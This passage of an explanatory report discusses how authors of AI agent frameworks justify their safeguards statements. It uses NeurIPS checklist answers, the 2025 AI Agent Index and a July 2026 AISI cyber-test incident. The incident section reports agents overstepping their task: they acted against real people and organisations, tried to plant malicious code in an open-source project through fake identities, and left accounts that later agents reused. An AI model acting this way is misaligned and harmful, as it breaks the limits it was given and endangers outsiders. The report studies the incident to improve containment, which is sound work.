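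The use terms should be a short description in the readme of intended and unsuitable uses. Putting them in the code's licence would stop few criminals and could disqualify the authors from the EU's open-source exemption. The contact address should reach at least two people, since students leave. The withdrawal plan should state who can take a file down, how users will hear about it and how long the authors will keep watching for reports.

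### The UK test incident of July 2026

Internet access and safeguard settings both mattered in a test that went wrong in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse to see the most the models could do.

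In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to generalise, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and reused.

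The sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, as intended, and no agent broke out of it. But its open internet connection let the agents reach systems outside AISI. A framework that runs programs in a container with network access left on has the same weakness.

AISI had turned the filters off, so the incident can't show how many of the 19 actions they would have stopped. This is why authors should record which safeguards were active. The model's name can matter as much as the settings, since Mythos 5 ships without Fable 5's safety classifiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

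A warning in the prompt is a poor substitute for blocking the network. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it hadn't thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. The instruction might have helped, but AISI concluded that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. A model may also fail to recognise that its targets are real. Anthropic found that in its own incidents, Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

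The unauthorised activity began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. Few people who download a research framework have a security team watching their traffic, so they need safeguards that block unauthorised activity more than ones that send alerts about it.

AISI's conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, although other agents overstepped even with correct instructions. The incident matters most for frameworks that give strong models hard security tasks. A framework that renames photographs is very unlikely to provoke anything similar. But one of AISI's remedies, requiring a reason for internet access instead of granting it by default, suits almost any framework.

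### What agent developers disclose

Commercial developers also rely on the safety of the underlying model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) covers public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a safety document) about the agent itself.

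In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer describes developers who "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying language model. Framework authors make the same inference when they rely on inherited safeguards. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone can falsely reassure buyers and regulators, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning.

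These products did not all have the safeguards in the table either. Of the 30, nine had documented sandboxing and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Some companies let customers build their own agents and leave the protections largely to those customers. For example, HubSpot's agent builder requires human approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval.

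The index covers products. To qualify, an agent had to work with little configuration and no software engineering, which rules out most research frameworks. It also needed a large or prominent developer or a lot of public interest. Staufer and colleagues read what companies published and didn't test the agents, so companies may have run safety tests they never disclosed. Only four developers sent substantive comments. The index is good evidence that the habit is common among major products, but it doesn't measure how common it is among academic releases.

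### Published answers to question 11

Four papers from 2026 illustrate how researchers justify their answers to the NeurIPS question on safeguards. They aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common each reason is.

**Nothing covered is released.** Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) answer "N/A" in *HIPPOSPARK* because they release only code, prompts, configurations and evaluation resources for public reasoning tests. When a model gets stuck on a problem, their system gives it advice from past solutions. The "N/A" is fairly convincing because they list what they release and what it is for. A reviewer would only need to check the list against the files.

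In *SkillFlow*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also answer "N/A", explaining that they release no new high-risk pretrained models or scraped datasets. Under question 13, however, they report releasing skill libraries and example run logs. Their release therefore resembles the example framework's, except that a SkillFlow skill is a short piece of strategic advice rather than a program. They could support their "N/A" by stating that someone had read the skills and logs and found nothing sensitive or harmful.

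**Claiming no risk beyond the base model.** *FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) answers "N/A" on safeguards because it releases no models or scraped data that pose misuse risks "beyond the underlying base LLMs". FlowSteer trains a small model to design workflows that a larger model carries out. The paper's main finding is that this works better than the alternatives on twelve datasets, so it claims greater ability without added risk.

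Both claims can be true. The datasets cover mathematics, question answering and programming, and a better score in mathematics doesn't necessarily help anyone do harm. But the authors need to make that argument in the checklist answer and support it by comparing their system with the bare model on harmless tasks that resemble a plausible misuse. They should also state whether they release the small model's weights.

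**The original terms still apply.** Chen and colleagues answer "yes". Their code edits facts stored in a model's weights, and they don't publish any edited models. They add that the original licences and terms still apply to the models they used. But one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, has an Apache licence, which doesn't restrict how it is used. Anyone with the code can also make an edited model, and in the experiments it changed 2,000 facts in a single batch.

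To support this reason, authors would have to quote a term that forbids the misuse and show that it binds the people who download the code. Chen and colleagues could make the better argument that earlier editing methods such as MEMIT are already public. They compare their method with MEMIT on accuracy, and could address the risk by adding a sentence on whether their method makes harmful edits any easier than MEMIT does.

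**It is a defensive tool.** None of the four papers gives this reason, but security researchers could plausibly use it. The claim needs evidence that defenders gain more than attackers. A framework that finds software flaws may help attackers first if they can exploit a flaw faster than the software's owner can fix it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's argument that whether defenders or attackers gain more depends on the field. It also notes that no public benchmark measures this for research agents that work without human help. Authors can still report whether they warned the affected parties before publishing and how long defenders need to act on a result.

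### A decision test

Inherited safeguards are a sufficient answer if all four of these conditions hold.

1. The provider's safeguards reach the user in every setup that the authors support.
2. The model's refusals hold inside the framework, with its tools and prompts.
3. The framework adds no material dangerous ability to what people could already do.
4. No artifact in the release is dangerous by itself.

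A setup counts as supported if the authors document it, test it or include a setting for it. The authors should also define "material" before testing, by naming the threats that concern them and the smallest gain that would change their decision. Otherwise, they will be tempted to call whatever they find immaterial.

Suppose the example framework's developers remove the local-model setting, publish only 40 skills after reading them all, and run another test with fake passwords.

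| Condition | Original plan | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards reach the user | No: one setting switches to Llama | Yes: the release supports only Claude, with the user's own key |
| Refusals hold | No: a forbidden action on 9 of 60 harmful requests | No: still 9 of 60 |
| No material dangerous ability | Unknown: the authors tested only everyday tasks | Probably: 22 of 60 fake-password tasks solved, against 21 with the bare model |
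| No artifact is dangerous alone | No: one skill gathers passwords | Yes, as far as the authors could tell from reading all 40 |

The framework still fails because of its refusals, so the authors need to add their own safeguards. A malicious user can delete the container and the approval prompts, but gains little from the framework beyond what the model alone offers, and Anthropic can still close the user's account. The container and the prompts do protect honest users, who face the larger remaining danger that their model will follow a harmful instruction hidden in a file.

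Failing the test doesn't make a release dangerous. HIPPOSPARK fails the first condition because it runs on open-weight Qwen models as well as a hosted one. It can still give a good answer, because advice on mathematics problems is unlikely to add any dangerous ability. The answer would need to rely on that reason and not on the provider's protections.

### A weak and a strong statement

A weak statement for the example framework might read as follows.

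> N/A. We release no model weights or scraped data. The model provider's usage policy still applies, and all our code is open to inspection.

This doesn't show that the release includes 400 programs or that one setting removes the provider's filters, and it gives no test result.

Answers on the NeurIPS form only need to be a sentence or two, so a strong answer can point to a fuller statement in the paper.

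> Yes. The appendix lists what we release and withhold, how we tested the framework for misuse, and which protections users can remove.

The fuller statement could then read like this, with invented results.

> We release the code, the prompts, 40 of our 400 skills and 60 of our 2,000 run logs. At least one of us has read every released skill and log. We deleted a skill that gathered saved passwords, because it worked without any model. Researchers can ask us for the other skills. The framework supports Claude Fable 5.2 through the user's own API key. On December 1, 2026, Anthropic's filters and account monitoring applied to this setup. They do not apply if someone edits the code to call a local model, and we cannot prevent that. Refusals are not a sufficient safeguard. Claude refused 54 of 60 harmful requests in chat, but the framework attempted a forbidden action on 9 of the 60. It completed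 57 of 60 similar harmless requests. By default, model-written programs run in a container with no network access, and the framework asks before any action it cannot undo. Users can remove both protections. On 60 tasks with fake passwords, the framework solved 22 and the same model with a command line solved 21. A test of this size could miss a modest gain. We did not test the framework on biology or on attacks against networks. Until December 2028, two of us will read reports sent to the address in the readme file. If we confirm that a file is dangerous, we will remove it and publish a notice.

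The statement takes about half a page. Reviewers can check something in most of its sentences, and it lists two protections that users can remove and one change that the authors can't prevent. Under the NeurIPS checklist's guidance on limitations, reviewers will be instructed not to penalise honesty. The same principle should apply to safeguards, since authors may worry that admitting weaknesses will count against them.

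### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can test most statements with these questions.

1. Does the list of released items match the files in the package?
2. Which files work without the provider's model, and has anyone read them?
3. Which models does the framework support, and which of the provider's protections apply to each?
4. Did the authors test refusals with the tools switched on, and with which model version?
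5. What did they compare the framework with when they claimed that it adds no risk?
6. Can a program that the model writes reach the internet by default?
7. Which protections would remain if a user edited the code?
8. Who would take down a dangerous file, and how would users find out?

The first two questions are probably enough for a set of prompts that helps a model solve geometry problems. A framework that runs programs or contacts outside systems needs all eight. If an answer is missing, the reviewer should normally ask for it before treating the omission as an ethics concern, because many authors will have the information but won't have thought to include it.

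### How much authors should have to write

There are good reasons to keep safeguards statements short. Most research carries little risk of misuse, and conferences already ask authors many other questions. At three hours per statement, 1,000 papers would take 3,000 hours. Much of the text would be boilerplate, which could make the few important statements harder to notice.

Safeguards can also make results harder to reproduce. SkillFlow cites its published skill libraries among the materials that let others repeat its experiments. If authors withhold such files whenever they can imagine a misuse, other researchers will not be able to check the findings, and some authors may use safety as an excuse to hide weak results.

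The case for longer answers is that short ones often leave out the evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* concludes that researchers are releasing artifacts more often, while independent safety checks remain partial, possible to evade, or dependent on restricted access. With a one-line "N/A", a reviewer can check only that there are no weights.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes extra requirements only for papers that claim a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. These papers would have to list each safety claim and assign the evidence for it to one of three tiers.

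| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | A full empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the authors' organisation | Background only, not a decision to release |

The restricted tier contains the most useful idea for framework authors. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let people withhold dangerous material, but would require them to weaken any claim that rests on withheld evidence. If the example framework's authors won't show anyone the 1,940 withheld logs, they shouldn't cite them as proof that the framework is safe.

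The proposal covers claims about frontier models that are likely to influence governance, standards or procurement, so it would not apply to most framework releases. It might apply to a security framework, because it also covers any paper that reports a test of autonomous hacking, whatever the result.

The controlled tier would be difficult to run. NeurIPS doesn't have the secure facilities or legal agreements for it, and there are few qualified reviewers, some of whom have ties to the companies whose claims they would judge. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a pilot of at most five papers a year, with five to seven panel members who have no ties to those companies. Authors might also pick the wrong tier on purpose, so reviewers would be able to challenge the choice.

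The first stage needs no panel and would be easy to adapt. It adds five questions to the checklist, but only authors who make a frontier safety claim have to answer the last four. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the first question takes minutes to answer and that a full list of claims may take several hours.

For frameworks, the gate could ask whether the system runs code or acts on outside services, and whether the release includes stored programs or run logs. If answering took five minutes per paper and 5% of papers then needed a three-hour full statement, 1,000 papers would take about 233 hours, compared with 3,000 if every paper needed one. The share might be well above 5%, since many new systems use tools, but even at 30% the total would be under 1,000 hours. The geometry prompts would need one sentence, and the example framework would need its half page.
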